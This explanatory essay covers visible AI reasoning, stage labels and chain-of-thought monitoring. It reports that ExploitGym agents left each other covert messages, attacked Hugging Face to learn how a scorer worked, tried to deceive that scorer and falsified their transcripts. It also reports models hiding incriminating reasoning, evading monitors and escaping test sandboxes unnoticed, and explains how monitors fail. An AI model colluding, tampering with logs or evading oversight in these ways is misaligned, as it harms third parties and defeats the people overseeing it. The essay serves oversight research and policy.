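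Adding structure doesn't necessarily make errors easier to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people answers from GPT-5 in six formats. One was ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The formats closest to stage labels divided the text into named parts, such as a plan and its execution or a series of smaller problems.

| Format | People who preferred it | Errors reported in correct reasoning | Planted errors located |
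|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

The plain text did best on both measures of accuracy, although slightly more people preferred the plan. But each person judged each format only once in this task, so the two accuracy figures for a format together come from at most 50 judgements. A false-alarm rate of 7.7% could mean 2 mistakes in 26, and 20.8% could mean 5 in 24. The planted errors also came from a different mix of problems in some formats. The study gives a reason to test structured displays before adopting them, but it is weak evidence that plain text is generally better.

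Finding an error is also easier than working out which steps produced the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured how changing one step of a model's reasoning affected later steps, then asked people which steps had an influence. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

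People who read a model's reasoning may therefore find a false statement in it and still misjudge what the model did with it. A customer who reads only a label has the same problem, because the label doesn't show how it affected the reply.

### A sentence of "thinking" before the reply

Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested something much closer to a stage label in *Watching AI Think*. They had 234 people tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. One group saw only the chatbot's advice. The other two first saw one or two sentences of "thinking" for five seconds. These described the chatbot's intention either to be supportive or to rely on expert knowledge.

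GPT-4o wrote the advice for all three groups from the same instructions, so the advice that came with the expert statement was no better founded. People who saw the expert statement still rated the chatbot higher for understanding and trust, at an average of 71.6 out of 100, compared with 61.7 from people who saw no statement. The supportive statement raised ratings of the chatbot's warmth from 4.0 to 4.7 out of 7.

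Some participants treated the statement as evidence about the advice. One wrote that the thinking "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". Cox and colleagues had told GPT-4o to stress reliable knowledge in the statement, so the display made this person trust the chatbot for a reason that was not true.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Only one of the four questions used to calculate the 71.6 was directly about trust, and the others were about whether the chatbot understood the person. The five-second pause may also have helped, since several participants said it made the chatbot seem to consider their problem carefully. Others found the wait irritating or the sympathy fake. Cox and colleagues did not test whether people followed the advice or accepted bad advice.

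The statement was also more flattering than an ordinary stage label. "Refuse" doesn't praise the assistant, and a company that uses a fixed list of labels can leave out any that do. But a label such as "applying expert knowledge" could have the same effect as the statement, even if the label doesn't influence the reply.

### From a full trace to one line

In another invented example, the phone company's assistant writes this before it refuses a refund:

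"The customer says we charged her twice. The account shows payments on 3 March and 5 March. The first may be a deposit, but the record doesn't show whether it is. Deposits are not refundable, so I will refuse the refund."

A one-line summary might be "Checked the account and applied the refund policy", and the label would be "refuse". Every version is accurate, but only the full text includes the guess about the deposit, which a customer who has never paid one could correct at once. From the summary, she learns that the assistant looked at her account, which may make her less likely to object, and from the label she learns only that it refused.

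The summary removes the uncertain word "may", the fact that the record does not cover the point, and the step where the decision went wrong. In Park and colleagues' terms, it turns a doubtful inference into an omission, the kind of error people found hardest to notice. A monitor that received only the summary would have the same difficulty. When Park and colleagues used a general question to ask models to check reasoning for errors, the models found 31% of omissions. Giving them a list of possible error types raised this to 79% with no increase in false alarms, but the list helps only if the remaining text gives some sign that a step is missing.

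*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that displayed summaries are far shorter than the hidden reasoning and sometimes misstate it, for example by presenting a tentative recollection as a definite value. This added certainty could make readers less careful, since people in Park and colleagues' study reported fewer errors when the wording was confident.

Participants in Palod and colleagues' study did somewhat worse with a summary than with the full reasoning (56.2% correct versus 60.4%), a difference that chance could explain. The gap was wider (51.8% versus 61.7%) among people who thought they might be able to solve the problem with more time. These people knew enough to check some steps, and a summary leaves them fewer to check. But people who said they already knew the answer did better with the summary, so it may be enough for someone who needs only a reminder.

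Young found that models often leave a hint out of their answers. A separate summariser could in principle show the user the hint, but only if its instructions tell it to keep such influences. A summariser told to be brief and clear would tend to remove them.

### Learning which wording works

The experiments above measured how people judged answers or rated a chatbot. None let people reword a request and watch a label change, so they provide no direct evidence that users learn from visible labels how to get different results. The argument that they do rests mainly on theory about how people respond to rules they can see.

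People use repeated questions to test a model. *Confirmation bias* describes 40 cases in which participants got contradictory information from the model, worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. They did this for a good purpose and without labels, so these cases don't show whether labels would make such probing quicker, or for whom.

The phone company could find out by giving volunteers one of two tasks. Some would have a legitimate request that the assistant often misreads, and others would play a person who wants a stranger's call records. Half of each group would see labels and replies, and the other half only replies. The company would count how many people succeeded within five attempts. These invented results show why it would need both tasks:

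| | Replies only | Labels and replies, first possibility | Labels and replies, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests that succeed | 60% | 80% | 62% |
| Forbidden requests that succeed | 5% | 6% | 15% |

Visible stage labels may mostly help honest customers explain what they need, or they may mostly help people disguise forbidden requests. A study needs both honest volunteers and attackers to measure the benefit and the danger. It also needs a group that sees only the replies, because people can already learn from a refusal that their wording failed.

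### Copying, misuse and outside checks

Developers also have a commercial reason to hide reasoning, because a rival can collect a model's text and train another model to reproduce it, a method called distillation. Developers use distillation legitimately too, and Young lists it among the ways they train open-weight reasoning models.

Visible reasoning makes this kind of copying more effective. If x is a question, r the reasoning and a the answer, a rival that sees only answers can train its model to increase log P(a | x). If the rival also sees the reasoning, it can increase

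log P(r, a | x) = log P(r | x) + log P(a | x, r)

The extra term trains the new model to work towards an answer. The answer to a multiple-choice question may be a single letter, while the reasoning may contain hundreds of words. Davies and Bearman accept that copying by other developers is a legitimate reason to be reluctant to make raw reasoning accessible.

The argument for hiding steps to prevent copying hardly applies to one-word stage labels. A million labels, each chosen from a list of four, carry at most 250 kilobytes of information. A rival could use them to imitate when the assistant refuses or asks for clarification, but it could learn much of that from the replies.

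The risk of misuse is another reason to hide a model's reasoning, because reasoning that explains a safety decision can help people get round it. Davies and Bearman also mention that models sometimes write dangerous information in their reasoning. The whole output can then be unsafe to publish even if the reply is safe.

But secrecy also prevents honest people from checking the model. The customer who never paid a deposit can't correct a guess she doesn't see. Outside researchers have a similar problem. Young could search the reasoning of 12 models because their developers make it available, but Duzan and Cooper Stickland had only summaries for some closed models.

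Davies and Bearman argue that outsiders can't reproduce a developer's scores for the quality or monitorability of a model's reasoning without seeing that reasoning. They therefore want developers to give qualified third parties access to the raw text and relevant details of the model's design. With that access, outsiders could also see whether a new model still writes out its reasoning. If a developer moved to a design that reasons mostly in internal states, outsiders might first notice the change when the readable text disappeared.

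This proposal answers much of the argument about copying, because an evaluator can examine the text without publishing it. Davies and Bearman suggest either placing evaluators inside companies or giving the job to an independent verification organisation. Both options depend on companies letting outsiders see enough to reach an unwelcome conclusion. Public attention may not be enough to change a company's decisions, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after finding that it was harder to monitor than earlier models.

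However, giving evaluators access doesn't help a customer who is disputing a bill. She needs to know which facts the assistant used, in a sentence such as "refused because the payment of 3 March may be a deposit". That would give her something specific to correct, and one such sentence would be of little use to a rival.

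## What deployed systems show, hide and log

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the original. *Learning to reason with LLMs* explains why. OpenAI wanted to be able to check the raw reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, such as the model manipulating its user. This required the model to write freely, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to follow its policies or please readers. It did not want to show users reasoning that lacked this training. It also cited user experience and its competitive advantage.

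Hiding the text from users preserves what a monitor can learn from it, but this does little for safety if no monitor is running. The competitive reason for hiding it applies either way.

### Who receives the reasoning

Anthropic and Google at first showed more than OpenAI did. Anthropic displayed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then moved to summaries with Claude 4 in May. Google replaced the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 with summaries that month. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models, has shown the full reasoning since it released DeepSeek-R1.

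The table compares the four. API customers are companies that send requests to a model from their own software. The entries on monitoring and outside access for the three American companies come from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the incident investigation described below, and the disclosures that Davies and Bearman collected.

| Developer | What users and API customers receive | What the company reports about monitoring | Access for outside evaluators |
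|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary | Monitors read the reasoning and actions of GPT-6 Astra in internal use, and a parallel system covers all external use with tools | About 1,300 raw transcripts, read at OpenAI's offices after an incident |
| Anthropic | A summary; at the launch of Claude 4, some customers could arrange to get the full text | Results of monitors with and without the reasoning, in tests of hidden sabotage | Generally seeks to share details of a model's design if they are highly relevant to a risk assessment |
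| Google DeepMind | A summary | Results of monitors that read the actions, the reasoning or both | May grant access to raw reasoning for a specific purpose |
| DeepSeek | The full reasoning | DeepSeek can't monitor copies that other people run | Anyone can run the models and keep the reasoning |

API customers pay for the hidden reasoning by the token, so if the phone company built its assistant on one of the three closed models, it would pay for text it could not log. It would still receive every stage label, because a label it asks for is part of the ordinary output. An operator can therefore log every label without the developer's permission. However, the developers' published results cover reasoning and actions, so applying them to labels requires inference.

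### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program using one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that work on their own with software tools, and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

OpenAI later let two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

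Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the code that was supposed to prove success. But they believed an automatic scorer would read their records and disqualify them for getting the code the wrong way, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

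About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The system had saved the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI had argued in 2024 that a monitor should read such text, but no monitor was reading it. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI later said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

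### What investigators could reconstruct

Wijk and colleagues worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done, including their raw reasoning.

The agents began their messages with the same two letters, which let the investigators pick out about 1.2 million entries from some 20 million. (Most of these were fragments of files.) The agents also coordinated their work with short tags such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. These tags are the nearest thing in the incident to stage labels, although the agents addressed them to each other. The tags were useful for finding and sorting messages, but the investigators needed longer text to learn what the agents were trying to achieve.

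Much of the evidence about the agents' motives came from their reasoning. A record of actions alone would show that agents broke into Hugging Face, but not whether they wanted to steal answers or study the scorer. In their reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. This is the agents' own account, and experiments have shown that written reasoning can omit things that influenced a model's behaviour. But the messages and the agents' later work on deceiving the scorer fit this explanation.

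The reasoning also helped when the record of actions was false. Some agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of the transcripts contain a falsified action. In one trial, a command that should have returned "REAL" appears in the record with the output "SPOOFTEST". The agent then wrote in its reasoning that the deception had worked.

At least a fifth of the agents expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts but did not seem interested in changing their reasoning. One wondered whether its thoughts were logged. The reasoning may have been candid partly because the agents didn't think of it as something the scorer would read. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra about a monitor made its reasoning less revealing, so investigators can't count on the same candour from agents that expect their reasoning to be read.

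All the falsified actions the investigators found were small, obvious trials. Subtler ones would have been harder to notice, so the true number could be higher.

To find out how much was missing from the transcripts, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had sent each one. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Some gaps arose when an agent's working environment restarted and wiped recent entries. Individual actions also had no timestamps, so the investigators had to reconstruct when each one happened.

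The greater difficulty was that many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing in six days. Sol made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

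### Whether a monitor would have caught it

OpenAI's claim is plausible, because a monitor could have missed most of the agents and still raised the alarm. More than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of the first message. If a monitor had only a 10% chance of flagging each of them, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flag would be

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

The agents wrote similar things, so a monitor that missed one would be more likely to miss the rest, and the real chance of detection would be lower. But the agents were not subtle. One wrote "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the board.

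Someone would also have had to act on an alert. Suppose OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents and its monitor wrongly flagged one in a hundred. Staff would have had about 300 false alarms to sort through, and might have reached the real alert too late.

Nobody outside OpenAI has tested the claim. OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the investigation would not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards work. OpenAI could run the monitor on the saved transcripts and publish when the first alert would have come and how many innocent agents the monitor flags. This would not show how the attack would have ended with the monitor switched on, because blocked agents might have tried something else, and no second group of agents did the same tasks with it on.

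Davies and Bearman also note that testers acting as attackers have found gaps in what monitoring covers, and cite METR's test of OpenAI's internal system in October 2026. A monitor that reads the relevant text can still misjudge it. According to Anthropic's assessment of its own security incidents, a model's reasoning could lead a monitor to classify forbidden activity as permissible. The small monitor in Howe and Carroll's experiment made the same kind of mistake.

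### Newer models reveal less

By the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI monitored all internal use of the model, including its reasoning. It had also extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use with tools, which it said came at "significant compute cost". But in the system card, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", so monitoring the model's reasoning was less informative than before.

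OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When told to evade monitors, Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument that a model has to write out hard calculations.

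OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on the company's own programming tasks. The two findings are hard to combine. If m is the number of misdeeds and d is the share that the monitor catches, the number of flags is m × d. Half as many flags then means

m(Astra) / m(Sol) = 0.5 / [d(Astra) / d(Sol)]

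OpenAI's figure measures better behaviour only to the extent that detection stayed constant, and its other tests suggest that detection from reasoning got worse. If the monitor catches the same share of misbehaviour in both models, Astra misbehaves half as often. If that share fell from a hypothetical 80% to 60%, Astra misbehaves about a third less often. If the share halved, Astra's behaviour did not improve, though this is unlikely if the monitor could also see what the models did.

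Anthropic and Google DeepMind have voiced similar concerns about their newest models, but they measured only small changes in how well the models control their reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its reasoning slightly better than Claude Mythos Preview with the most effective prompt. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon controls its reasoning no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro once the length of the text is taken into account, so greater control can't fully explain the concerns about Argon. In Anthropic's internal audits, more powerful models have recently shown less unfaithful reasoning.

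The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models from more than one developer. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitorability as covering evidence from actions and outputs as well as reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 interviews with experts to assess how oversight might weaken. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports results from tests of models before their release. It found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

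The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from their report. Without writing out any steps, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Astra's exact figure is uncertain because it is higher than AISI's earlier estimate.

Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI's results don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

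A third test, of monitors that check only actions, had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for an unnamed model from a developer that AISI did not identify.

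The 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of the total. Counting every run, it escaped unnoticed in about

0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16%

of them. AISI tested a version without its safeguards, so the rate for the released model could be lower. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

This result matters for reasoning monitors even though it doesn't involve one. When Astra attacked OpenAI's decoy without writing any reasoning, a monitor that could also see its actions still caught every attack. If models also get better at disguising their actions, monitoring those actions becomes a less reliable fallback. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

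### Five conditions for monitoring

Monitorability can fall for several reasons, and a single score would not show which one is responsible. Davies and Bearman divide the problem into five ordered conditions. If one fails, the later ones lose much of their value.

| Condition | How it can fail | What they want developers to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning, and needs to on complex tasks | It reasons in internal states | Raw reasoning and details of the design, for qualified outsiders |
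| People can read the text | It drifts into unfamiliar shorthand | Average readability on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| The text reflects the computation | The model makes up reasons afterwards, or hides content in its choice of words | Results of several kinds of faithfulness test |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or a misleading argument persuades it | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes |
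| Reading the reasoning adds to reading the actions | The reasoning gets worse, or monitors of actions get better | Detection rates with actions, with reasoning and with both |

The second condition is now a practical concern. In October 2026, OpenAI published a case of misbehaving agents with "plain-language interpretations" next to the original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled to follow the reasoning alone.

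A developer can use the fifth condition to judge whether keeping the reasoning readable is worth the trouble. The monitor in Baker and colleagues' cheating experiment did much better when it could read the reasoning, and *Monitoring Monitorability* likewise found that monitors do better with the reasoning than with actions alone. A small gain could mean either that the reasoning had become uninformative or that the actions were already enough.

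Stage labels fit this scheme poorly. A label such as "refuse" would get full marks for readability, but it fails the first condition because the assistant does not need to write it. The fifth condition is the most useful for the phone company. It can give one monitor the conversations with labels and another the same conversations without them, then count how many wrongful refusals each finds. If both find the same number, the labels add nothing to the log for finding wrongful refusals.

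Davies and Bearman also audited the latest disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, up to mid-October 2026. They marked all three developers "full" on the fifth condition and "partial" on the other four. A partial mark usually means the developer covered only one area or method, published the result in a separate research paper, or gave a summary without the raw data.

They conclude that developers could feasibly report the full set, because at least one developer has already reported each item. The marks support this only for the fifth item. No developer has yet reported any of the other four in full, so it remains to be shown that developers could feasibly report the full set.

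The list also leaves out important information. Davies and Bearman scored 21 possible disclosures from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria, such as how informative they are and whether outsiders could verify them. Optimisation pressure on the reasoning got the top score for informativeness but the lowest for verifiability, and did not make the list. Real incidents in which a behaviour got past a monitor scored one point less than detection rates in tests, and were also left out. A developer could therefore publish everything on the list without revealing that a monitor had failed in practice. Davies and Bearman describe their scores as indicative because only two people assigned and reviewed them.

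They let each developer choose its test, partly because a fixed test would be easier to game. The results therefore remain hard to compare, although the Frontier Model Forum had called for standardised evaluations in January. A developer whose model does badly on one test of faithfulness can also choose another. A possible compromise would be to publish what the tests measure but leave the questions with an outside evaluator, who could change them for each model.

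### Raw access for qualified outsiders

Publishing raw reasoning risks copying and misuse, and Anthropic warns that sharing details of a model's design carries a high risk of accidental leaks. Davies and Bearman therefore limit their proposal to qualified third parties, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the company under agreed terms.

This arrangement has a precedent in a pilot risk assessment in early 2026, when several developers shared internal models, including their raw reasoning, with METR. The July investigation examined a single event in more depth, and it shows that much depends on the terms of the arrangement.

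OpenAI could remove any non-public information from *Brief independent investigation*, the report by Wijk and colleagues, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators state that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. A company can therefore let outsiders read a model's reasoning and still protect commercial secrets, but the public has to trust the investigators' judgement about what is missing. One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent inquiry, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has.

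The investigators' findings also depended on how much time they had and which transcripts they saw. They first planned to spend two days at OpenAI with about 285 transcripts that the company had found by searching for signs of intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. Each return visit led them to expand and revise their account substantially. An evaluator with only two days and the first sample would have understood the incident less well, even with unedited reasoning.

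Davies and Bearman expect disclosure to cost little, since developers already publish safety tests with their models. That is reasonable for figures a company has already measured, but a thorough investigation costs more. The July investigation used about $400,000 of computing, and nine OpenAI researchers answered questions for it during a busy period. OpenAI could afford this, but a small developer might not be able to, and few outside organisations could pay for it themselves.

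Access at the time of release may also come too late. Inc. Russia reports that AISI, in a letter to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026, warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them to the public. Some models may never be released. OpenAI never intended the research model behind most of the July attack for production, so rules tied to public releases could have missed it. AISI said it would propose voluntary standards within weeks for monitoring advanced models and for the transparency of automated research.

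Nearly everything the public currently knows about monitoring inside these companies comes from what they choose to publish, which makes their policies difficult to compare. If one company reports more incidents than another, its models may behave worse, its monitors may be better, or it may be more open. Comparing DeepSeek with OpenAI also can't show the effect of displaying reasoning, because their models, users and safeguards differ too.

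### The legal duty to keep logs

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and major changes to the system, and let both its provider and the organisation using it monitor how it works. Other articles require both of them to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as those on data protection, provide otherwise.

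These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring or education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

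Article 12 does not mention reasoning or stage labels. It lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. They do not have to include the reason the system found a match.

A label or a chain of thought could still fall under the general rule if it is relevant to one of the rule's purposes. Suppose a health insurer uses a model to help set prices, which is a high-risk use, and the label "escalate" sends a case to a member of staff. The insurer would struggle to monitor the system without recording that label. The case for recording raw reasoning is weaker, particularly if the insurer receives only a summary from the model's developer. The article also doesn't require a system to write any reasoning.

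The phone company's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 12 would not apply to it. A complete log of labels would satisfy a rule about recording events for the insurer, but it would not show that the labels matched the replies or influenced them.
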